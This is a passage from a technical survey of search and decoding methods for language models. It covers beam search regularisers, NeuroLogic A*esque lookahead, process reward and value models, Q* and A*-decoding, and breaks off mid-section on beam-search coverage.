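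They connect this penalty with the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers tend to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the word "that" is optional. Without it, "you" carries more information because it both marks a new clause and begins its content. An empty translation is extremely uneven because all its information is in a single, very surprising token.

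The theorem explains little by itself, because an unlimited penalty for departing from greedy choices must produce greedy choices. The experiments are more informative. As Meister and colleagues increased λ, the translations found by exact search approached the BLEU of beam search, and translations with more even surprisal scored higher. With such penalties, beam search of width 500 kept a BLEU above 35, compared with 14.66 without them. But the two penalties that measured evenness most directly, the variance of surprisal and the difference in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, worked least well. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because neither also penalises high surprisal. The benefit of a narrow beam may therefore come mainly from avoiding very improbable tokens, such as an end-of-sentence token that comes too early, and less from evenness.

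### NeuroLogic A\*esque: looking a few tokens ahead

A narrow beam ignores what comes after the current token, which matters when the text must contain something specific. In an example from Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, a sentence has to include the word "snow". "Summer" is the more probable next word, but "winter" makes "snow" much more likely later on. Their algorithm adds an A*-style estimate of the future to beam search:

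1. Extend each of the k prefixes by every possible next token, as in beam search.
2. For each candidate, let the model write a continuation of l tokens, the lookahead.
3. Add the log-probability of the candidate so far to a heuristic computed from the lookahead.
4. Keep k of the best candidates, delete the lookaheads and repeat.

The lookahead can be a single greedy continuation, several sampled ones or the result of a small beam search. If there are several lookaheads, the algorithm uses the one with the highest heuristic value. When the text has no constraints, the heuristic is λ times the log-probability of the lookahead, so λ works like the weight in weighted A*. With λ = 1 and a lookahead of one token, even a beam of width 1 finds the most probable text in the small tree. A scores −0.511 − 1.204 = −1.715 and B scores −0.916 − 0.105 = −1.022, so the search picks B.

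The constraints are a list of conditions that the text must all meet. Each condition can offer alternatives, such as "run" or "running", and can also forbid a phrase. An earlier version of the algorithm, NeuroLogic, rewarded a prefix for being partway through a required phrase, so "apple" received half the credit for "apple tree". The new version also looks ahead. For each phrase still missing, it computes the probability that the phrase begins at each position in the lookahead, then adds the weighted logarithm of the highest probability to the score. A candidate can therefore rank higher because of a word that the model has not written yet but could easily write soon.

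Lu and colleagues tested the method mainly with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The gains were largest where the model had little or no training for the task:

- In writing a sentence that uses a given set of words, GPT-2 without any task training got an average overall rating of 2.70 out of 3 from human judges, compared with 2.50 for NeuroLogic. It also beat the versions of GPT-2 that had been trained for the task, the best of which got 2.60.
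- In writing questions around given keywords, the share of keywords included rose from 90.6% to 100%.
- In describing a table after training on 0.1% of the usual examples, beam search included 73.6% of the information, NeuroLogic 97.6% and the new method 100%.
- In translation with required terminology, BLEU rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over NeuroLogic.

The lookahead also helped without constraints, making beam search's short stories both more probable per token and better rated. Judges' overall ratings rose from 2.32 to 2.63, and perplexity, which falls as the average probability per token rises, went from 2.24 to 2.14. This is consistent with the translation results, because the method still uses a narrow beam and a lookahead too short to detect the benefit of ending early. In tests with constraints, performance improved up to a horizon of five to seven tokens and then declined.

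The name "A\*esque" fits because the method borrows A\*'s scoring but not its guarantee of optimality. It discards prefixes as beam search does, whereas A\* keeps them all on its open list. Its heuristic can overestimate the remaining cost, because a greedy continuation may be less probable than the best one of the same length, and can underestimate it, because it ignores everything beyond the horizon. Much of the improvement on constrained tasks comes from the additional terms, which represent user requirements that probability alone leaves out.

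### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most of these results come from small models trained for one task, but larger models can also give empty text the highest probability. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 prompts with three versions of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions that were trained to follow instructions.

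Other bad answers also ranked first. Alpaca's most probable answer to another 46 prompts was a marker meaning "no output", and Guanaco's most probable answer was often a piece of the prompt. The remaining answers were often good. Empty answers were concentrated among open-ended requests, which fits the explanation that many acceptable replies share the probability.

Instruction training also makes ordinary beam search safer. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared decoding methods on Llama-2-7B and its chat version in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*. They scored open-ended text with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text (higher is better). They chose the best settings for each dataset, with beam widths of 4 or 8.

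| Task and measure | Base model, beam search | Base model, sampling with temperature | Chat model, beam search | Chat model, sampling with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, accuracy | 17.21% | 16.30% | 28.81% | 25.47% |
| News articles, MAUVE | 41.33 | 95.40 | 71.01 | 83.84 |
| Encyclopedia articles, MAUVE | 27.41 | 94.54 | 87.20 | 80.45 |
| Books, MAUVE | 17.54 | 90.62 | 94.89 | 96.55 |

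Beam search made the base model repeat itself in open-ended text, but most of this problem disappeared in the chat model. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the chat model being more certain about each next token and partly to its less repetitive training data. On mathematics, beam search beat a single sample from either model, but they also found that majority voting over several samples can outperform such methods.

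Searching for more probable text can still make the output worse after a model has been trained on human preferences. *From r to Q* (2024) tested beam search on a 6-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries that people prefer. With GPT-4 as the judge, two beams improved the summaries, but more than two made them worse and much longer. The translation models had erred towards texts that were too short, so the direction of the error evidently depends on how training has distorted the probabilities.

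For reasoning problems, the main question is whether more probable answers are more often correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested this with eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Across different problems, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, because models tend to be more certain about easy problems. But a search has to choose between answers to the same problem, and among those the correlation between probability and correctness was as often negative as positive and averaged zero on every benchmark except one, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The correlation was stronger for problems that the model answered correctly more often.

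Methods designed to find more probable answers did find them, but the answers were not reliably more correct. No method consistently beat sampling at a low temperature, and weighting majority votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally. Zenn and Geiping's beam search used widths of only 1 to 3 and divided the log-probability by length, so it provides little evidence about wide beams. But the comparison between answers to the same problem doesn't depend on the search algorithm, and it is stronger evidence against using probability as a guide. It also agrees with the drop Hariri and colleagues saw when they picked the chain with the highest average token log-probability. For search over whole reasoning steps, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that guidance by perplexity did not help at any beam width.

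Models that write long reasoning can also get stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop? (2025)* tested several open models on competition mathematics, and all of them looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that supplied its training examples barely looped. Once a loop starts, each repeated token can be nearly certain, so a search guided by probability tends to stay in the loop.

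None of these tests used exact search on a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether an empty answer is still the most probable output of the largest models of 2026. Instruction training has clearly reduced the problem. There is still only weak evidence that more probable answers to a given problem are more often correct. Where probability and quality diverge, a better search for probable text gives worse text, so the search needs a different score.

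Yoshida and colleagues tried a modest change of this kind on the base LLaMA-7B model. They trained a classifier to estimate, from an unfinished answer, the probability that the finished one would be good, with a reward model supplying the labels. By Bayes' rule, ranking texts by their probability given that they are good is the same as ranking them by

log-probability of the text + log of the probability that a text beginning this way is good

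Human judges preferred the answers from beam search of width 5 with this score on 55.0% of 248 prompts and those from ordinary beam search on 30.5%, with ties on the rest. Avoiding empty answers accounts for only part of the gain. On the prompts where ordinary beam search wrote something, the new answer still got a higher reward-model rating in 59.9% of cases and a lower one in 19%. The human ratings are stronger evidence, because the same reward model had also labelled the classifier's training data.

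## What the heuristic for a partial solution estimates

The model's probability is a poor guide to which of two answers to the same problem is correct, so a search over reasoning steps usually ranks its prefixes by a score from another source, called a reward or a value. In *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for not clearly separating scores that guide a search from scores that train a model. A score that only guides a search may measure whether the reasoning so far is correct, how often the model would finish it correctly, or whether any continuation could reach a correct answer.

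### Correct, likely to succeed, or able to succeed

A process reward model (PRM) scores the correctness of each step already in a prefix, and a search can combine these scores by taking their product, average or minimum.

A value model estimates the chance of success, v, which is the probability that the language model ends with the correct answer when it samples a continuation of the prefix.

The best result reachable from a partial solution is 1 if at least one continuation ends with the correct answer and 0 if none does. This is the optimal Q-value in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions for long-term reward.

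The Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, shows the difference. From 1, 1, 1 and 8, the solution is (1 + 1 + 1) × 8. The opening step 1 + 1 = 2 leaves 1, 2 and 8, which can still make 24. Opening with 1 × 1 = 1 is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 8, which can make at most 16. Step correctness is 1 for both openings, while the best reachable result is 1 for the addition and 0 for the multiplication.

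*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) compares two labels for each step, one for whether it is correct and one for whether it is both correct and helpful towards the answer. The two labels agreed on only 56.9% of steps in the Game of 24. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, they agreed on 98.6%, so correct steps were rarely unhelpful.

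### A mistake that later text could retract

The best reachable result is a good guide in the Game of 24 because the rules don't let a player take back a move, but a model writing text can correct an earlier step. Suppose a model is solving 2x + 4 = 10 and writes "2x = 14". Step correctness is 0. If 30% of the model's continuations correct the line and reach the right answer, the chance of success is 0.3. The best reachable result is 1, because the model could write "That is wrong. 2x = 6, so x = 3."

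A sentence correcting earlier mistakes could follow almost any prefix, even a digression or a page of nonsense, because language models give every token some probability, however small. The best reachable result is therefore 1 for practically every unfinished prefix with room left for a correction. A heuristic that estimates this result cannot rank those prefixes because it gives them all the same value.

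The best reachable result becomes useful again if the search counts only some continuations. For example, the search can estimate the chance that at least one of K random continuations would succeed. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives this chance as 1 − (1 − v)^K for a solver that draws K continuations and can recognise a correct one, where v is the chance that a single continuation succeeds. With K = 1 the formula gives v, and as K grows it approaches the best reachable result.

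| Chance of success, v | K = 4 | K = 32 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

At K = 1,000 all four prefixes look the same, but a moderate K can separate weak prefixes better than v does. The gap between prefixes with v = 0.05 and v = 0.01 grows from 0.04 to 0.53 at K = 32. The gap between prefixes with v = 0.80 and v = 0.30 shrinks from 0.50 to 0.24 at K = 4 and vanishes at K = 32. The best K therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

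Setlur and colleagues tested this with a small Gemma model they had trained on the MATH collection. They guided beam search by estimating how likely an imagined solver, which they call the prover, was to succeed. A prover with K = 4 guided the search better than provers with K = 2 or K = 32. A prover that is too strong succeeds as easily after a useless step as after a useful one. When they used scores from strong provers as training rewards, the resulting model only rephrased the question and never solved it.

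Their score also adds to v a multiple of the step's progress, meaning the change it caused in the prover's chance of success. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55, and another step, from a different prefix, raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by chance of success alone keeps the first prefix. If the prover is the model itself and the multiple is 1, the scores are 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the search keeps the second.

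Another reason to prefer a moderate K is that a search tries several continuations and drops the bad ones, while v is the chance of success when the model finishes the prefix in a single random attempt. The search's chance of success from a given prefix is therefore higher than v, though still well below the best reachable result.

How far below depends on how often models repair their own mistakes. In *FoE* (2026), true corrections made up 67.1% of the cases in the first solution that reasoning models wrote, and fake corrections, which only appear to fix the error, made up 32.4%. True corrections were less common in later solutions within the same text. In *First Try Matters* (2025), reasoning models' reflections mostly confirmed an earlier answer and seldom corrected it. A flawed prefix therefore makes a correct answer less likely in practice, even though a correct ending always exists.

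### What a PRM should do after an error

Retractions also make step correctness harder to define. Human labellers for PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels, stopped at the first error in each solution, so a PRM that learns from those labels is trained on few examples of later steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

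Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a similar idea into the scorer. Their model treats a prefix as valid if it contains no unresolved error. For each new step, it estimates a break probability, that the step makes a valid prefix invalid, and a repair probability, that it makes an invalid prefix valid again. The new score is

previous score × (1 − break) + (1 − previous score) × repair

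Suppose the score starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 because the line "2x = 14" has a break probability of 0.9. If the next line corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the score rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. Without the repair term, it would stay at about 0.1, and a beam search would probably drop a prefix that is now sound. When Gan and colleagues removed the repair term, average beam search accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell from 72.2% to 68.9%.

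### Where the scores come from

The simplest heuristic is the language model's own evaluation of a partial solution, which requires no trained scorer. Tree of Thoughts used this approach to raise GPT-4's success rate on the Game of 24 from 4% with a single chain of thought to 74%. Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* that this works only where the model's existing knowledge is enough for the evaluation, and that such methods are mostly applied to shallow problems. They instead trained a value function and used it on trees up to 64 levels deep.

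A search can also score a prefix with rollouts, in which the model completes the prefix several times and the program checks the results. MCTS often does this during the search. Rollouts require a lot of computation, since scoring 16 candidates with eight rollouts each takes 128 completions. They also require some way to judge the completions, because the correct answer is unknown when a user asks a question. Researchers therefore often run the rollouts in advance, on training problems with known answers, and train a scorer to predict the results.

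The quantity a scorer learns to estimate depends on how its training labels are computed from rollouts. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish soft labels, the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer, from hard labels, which are 1 if any rollout does. Soft labels estimate the chance of success, but with considerable noise. If the true chance is 0.5, eight rollouts produce exactly four successes only 27% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the result as a count of successes in a number of trials, whereas most training methods treat the observed fraction as the exact probability.

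Hard labels estimate the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each rollout from a prefix has a 0.1 chance of success, eight independent rollouts will give the prefix the label 1 in 57% of cases. A scorer that fits the labels well will therefore give such prefixes an average score of about 0.57.

Many models trained on such labels are called process reward models (PRMs), although neither scheme measures whether a step is correct. According to *SCAN* (2025), such a scorer estimates only how likely the model that wrote the rollouts is to reach the correct answer. This differs from step correctness because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels, based on rollouts from seven models, with human judgements of the same steps and found that they agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement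 rose to between 66.7% and 71.0% when another language model removed the rollouts that had succeeded by correcting the step in question.

Yu and colleagues use an even simpler scheme that needs no extra rollouts. They sample complete chains for each training problem, check the final answers and label every prefix 1 if its chain ends correctly and 0 if not. The label doesn't show whether an individual step is correct, but training on it produces a value model. Suppose a prefix occurs in ten training chains, three of which end correctly. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the ten labels, 0.3, which estimates the chance of success from that prefix. In practice, most long prefixes occur in only one chain, so the scorer has to learn from similar prefixes.

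### Which quantity guides a search better

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early comparison, a model trained on step labels chose better among 500 complete solutions than one trained on final answers. This tested only how well the models score complete solutions, and a model that does that well can still be a poor heuristic for partial ones.

Yu and colleagues tested three scorers as heuristics, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to write the steps. In the Game of 24, about 10% of the chains sampled without guidance were correct. Beam search with a value model raised this to about 80%, while a PRM trained only on step correctness failed to guide the search to correct answers. A third scorer, trained to reward steps that were both correct and helpful, learned faster than the value model and eventually performed about as well. On GSM8K with 20 sampled paths, 65.8% of the final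 chains were correct with the value model, 65.9% with the PRM and 67.4% with the scorer for helpful steps. Both results fit the agreement between the labels, since the choice of which quantity to estimate mattered only in the Game of 24, where a correct step is often useless.

Gan and colleagues compared two scorers of the same size on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. Their generator was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that solves 65.8% of these problems with one chain and no search. In beam search of width 4, with eight candidates for each prefix, a scorer trained on human step labels lowered accuracy to 59.8%, while one trained on final outcomes raised it to 75.2%.

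That gap doesn't show that chance of success is the better quantity to estimate, because the two scorers also learned from different data. The step-trained scorer used a fifth of PRM800K, while the outcome-trained one used a separate, larger collection. A 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen developers, trained on far more step-level data, reached 74.0% in the same test. Gan and colleagues also trained their own architecture on each kind of label separately. In beam search, outcome labels gave 69.5% and step labels 59.7%. On ProcessBench, which tests finding errors in written solutions, step labels did better, scoring 58.3 against 56.2 for outcome labels. Training on both kinds gave the best results on both tests.

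*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) combines the two quantities in a formula modelled on A*. A PRM, which scores the path so far, serves as g, and a value model, which estimates how the path will turn out, serves as h. In the paper's tests, the PRM detected errors better in the early steps of a chain and the value model did better in the later ones. This is plausible, because the outcome early in a chain still depends on many unwritten steps, while near the end a single mistake often determines it. With 100 sampled paths on MATH500, beam search guided by the combined score was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than with a PRM alone.

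The sum only loosely resembles the one in A*, because step correctness and chance of success do not add up to a meaningful total, as g and h add up to the length of a route on a road map. An exact value model would also make the PRM's score redundant, because the chance of success already accounts for any mistake in the prefix. The sum is better understood as combining two imperfect measurements that partly correct each other's errors. *SCPRM* (2026), on answering questions from knowledge graphs, also adds past rewards to expected future rewards.

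### Q*: best-first search with a learned Q-value

The best-known method of this form is Q*, by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**. It ranks each prefix s by

f(s) = g(s) + λ × h(s)

where g combines the scores of the steps so far, λ sets the weight of the heuristic and h estimates the best reachable result, taken as the highest Q-value among six steps that the language model proposes. The search runs the same loop as A*, except that f measures merit instead of cost, so it always takes the open prefix with the highest f. Expanding a prefix adds six longer ones to the list, one for each proposed step.

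A step is one line of text in mathematics and a block of 24 tokens in programming. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, collect six finished chains, and return the one with the highest f.

They propose three ways to label training examples for the Q-value model, all starting from chains that the language model writes for problems with known answers:

- Fitted Q-iteration works backwards from the end of each chain. The last step gets the label 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Every earlier step gets the highest value that the previous version of the scorer gives to any of the proposed next steps, multiplied by a discount factor. Training then repeats with the new labels. Each round carries the outcome back by one step, so it takes about 11 rounds to reach the beginning of a typical MATH solution, which has 11 steps.
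- Learning from rollouts completes the prefix many times and uses the result of the best completion.
- Completion by a stronger model, such as GPT-4, uses the result of that model's continuation.

These labels differ in what they estimate. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the best of several rollouts gives the same result as a hard label. A scorer trained on it estimates a solver's chance of succeeding at least once in that many attempts, not the best result that any text could reach. Completion by a stronger model estimates that model's chance of success, and a strong enough model would succeed from almost any prefix. Wang and colleagues found rollouts the most effective and robust of the three. Limits on the continuations make the estimate less faithful to the optimal Q-value, but they also make it useful as a guide.

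Wang and colleagues defined g differently for each benchmark. On GSM8K, it was the lowest score a PRM had given to any step so far. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, it was a penalty of 0.5 whenever the unfinished code contained an error such as a mismatched bracket, and the search cancelled the penalty if later code fixed the error. On MATH, they set g to 0 because their PRM's training data included problems from the MATH test set. Without g, the algorithm is greedy best-first search, which always extends the prefix with the highest estimated future value and ignores the quality of the steps already taken.

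Dropping g does less harm here than it would on a road map, because all correct answers are worth the same and the search doesn't need the shortest path to one. If a correct answer could be reached through a fixed set of proposed steps, a perfect estimate would lead straight to one, because every prefix with a value of 1 would have at least one continuation with a value of 1. With an imperfect estimate, the search can follow a wrong path to its end, but finishing six chains gives some protection against that.

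| Generator | Benchmark | One chain | Best-of-N with the Q-value model | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained on MetaMath | GSM8K | 65.2% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on synthetic data | MATH | 41.9% | 46.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 50.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | MBPP | 74.6% | 75.0% | 77.0% |

Adding the PRM as g raised the GSM8K result from 78.8% to 80.8%. Best-of-N with the PRM alone scored 72.1%. No best-of-N baseline used both scorers, so some of the two-point gain may come from choosing better among finished chains.

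The comparison between best-of-N and Q* is fair in that both used the same Q-value model, but they may have used different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues report neither token counts nor the number of chains in best-of-N. Q* generates six candidates at every step, so even a search that never changed branch would use about as many tokens to finish one chain as ordinary sampling uses for six. Finishing six chains could take as many tokens as 36 ordinary ones, minus the tokens saved where chains share a beginning. The formula for h may add to this because, read literally, it requires six proposed next steps for every open prefix, including those that the search never extends.

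If the baseline was best-of-6, then Q* probably used several times as much computation. The gain is about 57 of 1,319 problems on GSM8K and 55 of 5,000 with DeepSeek-Math. Either gain could come from better guidance or from generating more text, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

### A*-decoding: a penalty for every fall in the score

*A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025), a later method centred on token counts, uses a PRM that reads the whole prefix and returns a reward r between 0 and 1. The heuristic is h = 1 − r, so lower values are better. Chatziveroglou describes h as a measure of the quality of the text so far, and it does not estimate the distance to an answer. The cost g is the sum of all the decreases in h along the path, which treats improvement as distance travelled. A step that lowers h from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 0.2 to g, and a step that raises h adds nothing.

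Adding g and h has a surprising result. Any change in h along the path is either an improvement or a deterioration, so the current h equals the starting h, minus all improvements, plus all deteriorations. Since g is the sum of all improvements, adding it to h cancels them:

f = starting h + the sum of all deteriorations in h

The heuristic h worsens when the reward falls, and the starting value is the same for every prefix, so A*-decoding ranks prefixes only by how much their reward has fallen along the way. Four paths that start with a reward of 0.5 illustrate this.

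| Reward along the path | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The search ranks a path that stays at 0.5 above one that dips to 0.4 and then reaches 0.9. It ties the path that stays at 0.5 with one that climbs steadily to 0.9, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties. The search returns the first finished chain that reaches the front of the list, so it can return a chain with a mediocre final reward instead of one with a final reward of 0.9.

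The method can also be described as Dijkstra's algorithm, or A* with no lookahead, where the cost of a step is the fall in reward it causes. Chatziveroglou points out that the cost function satisfies consistency, the condition under which A* never has to reopen a node. But g is defined so that this condition would hold even if the rewards were random numbers, so consistency is not evidence that the rewards lead to correct answers.

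The formula penalizes mistakes even after the model corrects them. When the model writes "2x = 14" and then corrects it, the reward may fall and recover, but the fall stays in f for the rest of the path. Noise in the PRM has a similar effect. A prefix whose reward drops from 0.9 to 0.8 five times, recovering each time, gets the same penalty as one whose reward falls once from 0.9 to 0.4. Longer chains have more opportunities for such drops. But a sudden fall in the PRM's score may be good evidence that a step is wrong, so a search that avoids such falls could work well.

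Chatziveroglou tested the method on MATH500 with four small models and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The search used 16 proposed continuations for each prefix and capped how many it kept at each depth. The baselines included best-of-64 and particle filtering, which extends a group of chains step by step and resamples them in proportion to their PRM scores. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens per problem in brackets.

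| Generator | One chain | Best-of-64 | Particle filtering | A*-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6% (583) | 51.4% (30,783) | 64.0% (38,856) | 64.4% (35,365) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% (581) | 72.6% (35,150) | 77.0% (36,291) | 76.4% (37,567) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2% (617) | 85.2% (38,558) | 79.8% (30,994) | 83.0% (28,307) |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% (527) | 89.4% (33,344) | 87.0% (29,412) | 88.2% (23,037) |

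With the two Llama models, A*-decoding was clearly more accurate than best-of-64 and generated slightly more tokens. With the two Qwen models, best-of-64 was more accurate, but A*-decoding generated 27% and 31% fewer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the difference in accuracy was six problems out of 500. The Qwen models were much better than the Llama models with a single chain, so best-of-64 probably had more correct chains to choose from.

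A*-decoding also needed fewer tokens than best-of-N on the Llama models. Best-of-N needed about 32,000 tokens to get Llama-3.2-1B above 50%, and A*-decoding needed 18,000. Getting Llama-3.1-8B to 70% took about 17,000 tokens with best-of-N and about 8,000 with A*-decoding.

On both Llama models, particle filtering was within a point of A*-decoding's accuracy, using the same PRM but none of A*'s formulas. Most of the gain over best-of-N on those models seems to come from using the PRM on unfinished chains, whatever the exact search rule. On the Qwen models, A*-decoding was 1.2 and 3.2 points more accurate than particle filtering and used fewer tokens, so the search rule may matter more there.

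Chatziveroglou also found that Llama-3.2-1B with A*-decoding came close to the 65.2% that Llama-3.1-70B achieved with a single chain. The larger model has about 70 times as many parameters, but it generated only 391 tokens per problem, about a ninetieth as many as the small model. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the small model used about 1.3 times as much as the large one. This estimate excludes the PRM, which is several times larger than the 1-billion-parameter generator. A*-decoding called the PRM about 30% less often than particle filtering did, but best-of-N needs only one call for each finished chain.

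AIME 2024 is a harder competition with only 30 problems, so its results are weak evidence. With Llama-3.2-1B, A*-decoding solved 4 problems and best-of-64 solved 1. With Qwen3-8B, A*-decoding solved 9 and best-of-64 solved 11.

Chatziveroglou also replaced the PRM with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter one and ran Llama-3.2-1B on 100 of the MATH500 problems. The larger PRM gave clearly higher accuracy at every token budget. With the smaller one, raising the number of candidates to 32 brought no meaningful improvement, and the search used fewer tokens on average. Chatziveroglou attributes this to a failure to pursue promising paths in depth. The generator and the search rule were the same, so changing the PRM was enough to remove the benefit of more candidates. Size may not be the only cause, because the two PRMs come from different developers.

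## The candidate set: searching only what the model proposes

Q* and A*-decoding both choose among steps that the language model has written, so even a perfect scorer cannot pick a correct step that the model didn't propose. Sharon estimates the number of possible next steps as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the step's length, which is about 10^94 for a 20-token line and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Any proof that a search finds the best path therefore applies only to the tree built from the K steps the model proposes at each prefix.

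### Six proposals, or the first five to arrive

Wang and colleagues set K to 6 in Q*, both during the search and when computing the training labels for fitted Q-iteration. A scorer trained on those labels estimates the best result reachable through the model's proposals. It can correctly give a low value to a prefix with a short correct ending if the model almost never writes that ending. All six proposals go on the open list and stay there, so Q* can return to any of them.

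A*-decoding draws more proposals, usually 16, but Chatziveroglou allows only five prefixes at each depth of the whole tree. The program keeps the first five to arrive and discards the rest, whatever their scores. Unless a separate score threshold removes some earlier, the first expansion fills depth 1 with its first five proposals and discards the other eleven. Expanding one of those five then fills depth 2. If the search later goes back to one of the other four, there is no room for that prefix's continuations. With these settings, A*-decoding works much like a greedy search that compares five proposals at each step.

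Chatziveroglou tried caps of 5, 10 and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500. The cap of 5 gave the best accuracy, close to 65%, with the fewest tokens, and Chatziveroglou suggests this is because a narrow tree leaves more of the budget for searching deeper. With 16 proposals per prefix, only the cap of 20 leaves room for a second prefix's continuations, so returning to earlier prefixes probably helped little in this test, at least with this PRM.

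### What a perfect heuristic could achieve

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each proposal is right half the time, and a perfect heuristic identifies a right step immediately. With six proposals per step, the chance that all are wrong is 1/64. A search that keeps one right proposal at each step and never goes back succeeds with probability (63/64)^10, or about 85%, and generates at most 60 steps. A complete sampled chain is right with probability 1/1,024, because all ten steps must be right. Best-of-N with a perfect final scorer therefore needs about 1,970 chains to reach 85%.

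| Method | Steps written | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six proposals per step, never going back | at most 60 | 85% |
| Six proposals per step, going back when stuck | about 61 | 98% |
| First five of 16 proposals, never going back | at most 160 | 73% |
| One proposal at a time until one is right | 20 on average | 100% |
| 1,970 complete chains | 19,700 | 85% |

Backtracking helps because about three of the six proposals at each step are right, so a search that gets stuck below one of them can try another. About 90% of the remaining failures happen at the first step, where there is no earlier step to return to. Using twelve proposals at the first step and six at the others would raise the success rate to 99.97%.

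*Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (2026) reports the same weakness in recommendation models that represent each product as a short sequence of codes. In one test, a beam of width 50 kept about 89% of the ten best sequences found by exact search, and every sequence it lost was dropped at the first code. Using a wider beam at the first code and narrower beams later, without increasing the total width, recovered 1 to 11 percentage points more of the exact results across the settings tested.

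The method in the fourth row of the table uses the least compute because it never draws more proposals than it needs. *MITS* (2025) also varies the number of proposals from step to step instead of fixing K. But real heuristics make mistakes, so a search that keeps drawing until a proposal passes will eventually accept a wrong step.

Writing 60 steps one level at a time has less advantage over writing them as six complete chains when the model is stronger. If each proposal is right 90% of the time, at least one of the six chains is right in 92% of cases. At 95%, this rises to 99.6%, which leaves little room for improvement.

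One step can also be much harder than an average of one half suggests. If the model proposes the right move only 1% of the time at one of the ten steps, six proposals include it 6% of the time, and the search that never goes back succeeds 5% of the time. Complete chains succeed about once in 51,000 attempts, and the heuristic is not the cause of either failure.

### Getting different proposals

The calculation assumes the six proposals are independent. If they are rewordings of only two ideas, each independently right half the time, the chance that at least one is right falls to 3/4 per step, and the success rate over ten steps falls from 85% to 6%.

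Sharon describes several ways to get more variety. A program can penalise phrases from earlier proposals, or reject a proposal whose meaning is too close to another. It can also ask the model to list several different next steps in one reply. According to Sharon, such a list is often less varied than independent samples, because models trained to follow instructions tend to fall back on a few likely lines of reasoning.

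*PATHFINDER* (Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) varied the sampling settings between branches and made the model rewrite any step that nearly repeated an earlier one. The paper compared this tree search with sampling complete chains from LLaMA-7B on a common-sense quiz, using the same rule to choose the final answer. The tree did better only with eight or more proposals per prefix. Generating a tree that wide took 0.6 GPU-hours, compared with 0.07 for eight complete chains. Accuracy fell again when there were too many proposals for the scorer to rank well.

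### How many draws beam search needs

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, calculate how many draws a beam search needs to keep the right answer. They use two "coverage coefficients", which are different from coverage as the share of problems solved:

- The token-level coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of the right next token, which is the average number of draws until that token appears.
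- The sequence-level coefficient is the product of the token-level coefficients along the whole answer, which is the average number of complete chains until one is right.

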